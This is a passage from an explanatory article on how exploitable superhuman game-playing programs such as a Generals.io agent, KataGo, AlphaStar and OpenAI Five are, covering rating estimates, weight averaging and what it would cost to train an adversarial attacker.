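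Straka and colleagues also estimate from the results that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half of the games. The highest-rated person in the records had a rating of 109. The estimate assumes that only a stronger player could beat the program, but the Go attackers beat KataGo even though they lost to novices.

An earlier Generals.io program had shown how a high rank can hide a weakness. After plain self-play, it reached the top 100 on the ladder by attacking almost constantly, but players who knew how to defend and build up a lasting advantage could beat it. Straka changed the rewards and added a small pool of past versions as opponents, which brought it into the top 25.

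The new program needed neither change. Its final network is a running average of the networks from about the last 1,000 training steps. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves some skill against opponents the latest network no longer plays. The averaged network was stronger than the latest one in direct matches. Averaging may provide some of the benefit of training against a population, but nobody has tested whether it reduces exploitability.

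Training an attacker against the program would test it directly and take fairly little compute. The program took 672 GPU-hours to train. If an attacker needed 14% of that, as the cyclic attacker did against KataGo, it would take about 94 GPU-hours, or one day on the four GPUs used to train the program. A failed attack would not prove the program safe, but it would be the first evidence from an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

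### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar's training league did include exploiters that searched for weaknesses. Its test against humans was less demanding in one respect, because its ranked opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it from one game to the next as Mithraaaa could.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The teams have opposed interests, so exploitability applies if each team counts as one player. If a person took over one of the program's five characters, the team would again have the problem of unfamiliar partners.

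According to Straka and colleagues, OpenAI Five trained through self-play and games against a pool of its past versions, with hand-designed rewards during the game. It reached superhuman strength, but people still found exploits. Czarnecki and colleagues mention these exploits but don't say how often they worked. People playing in public can discover such exploits only if enough of them try unusual strategies and someone recognises why a strategy worked.
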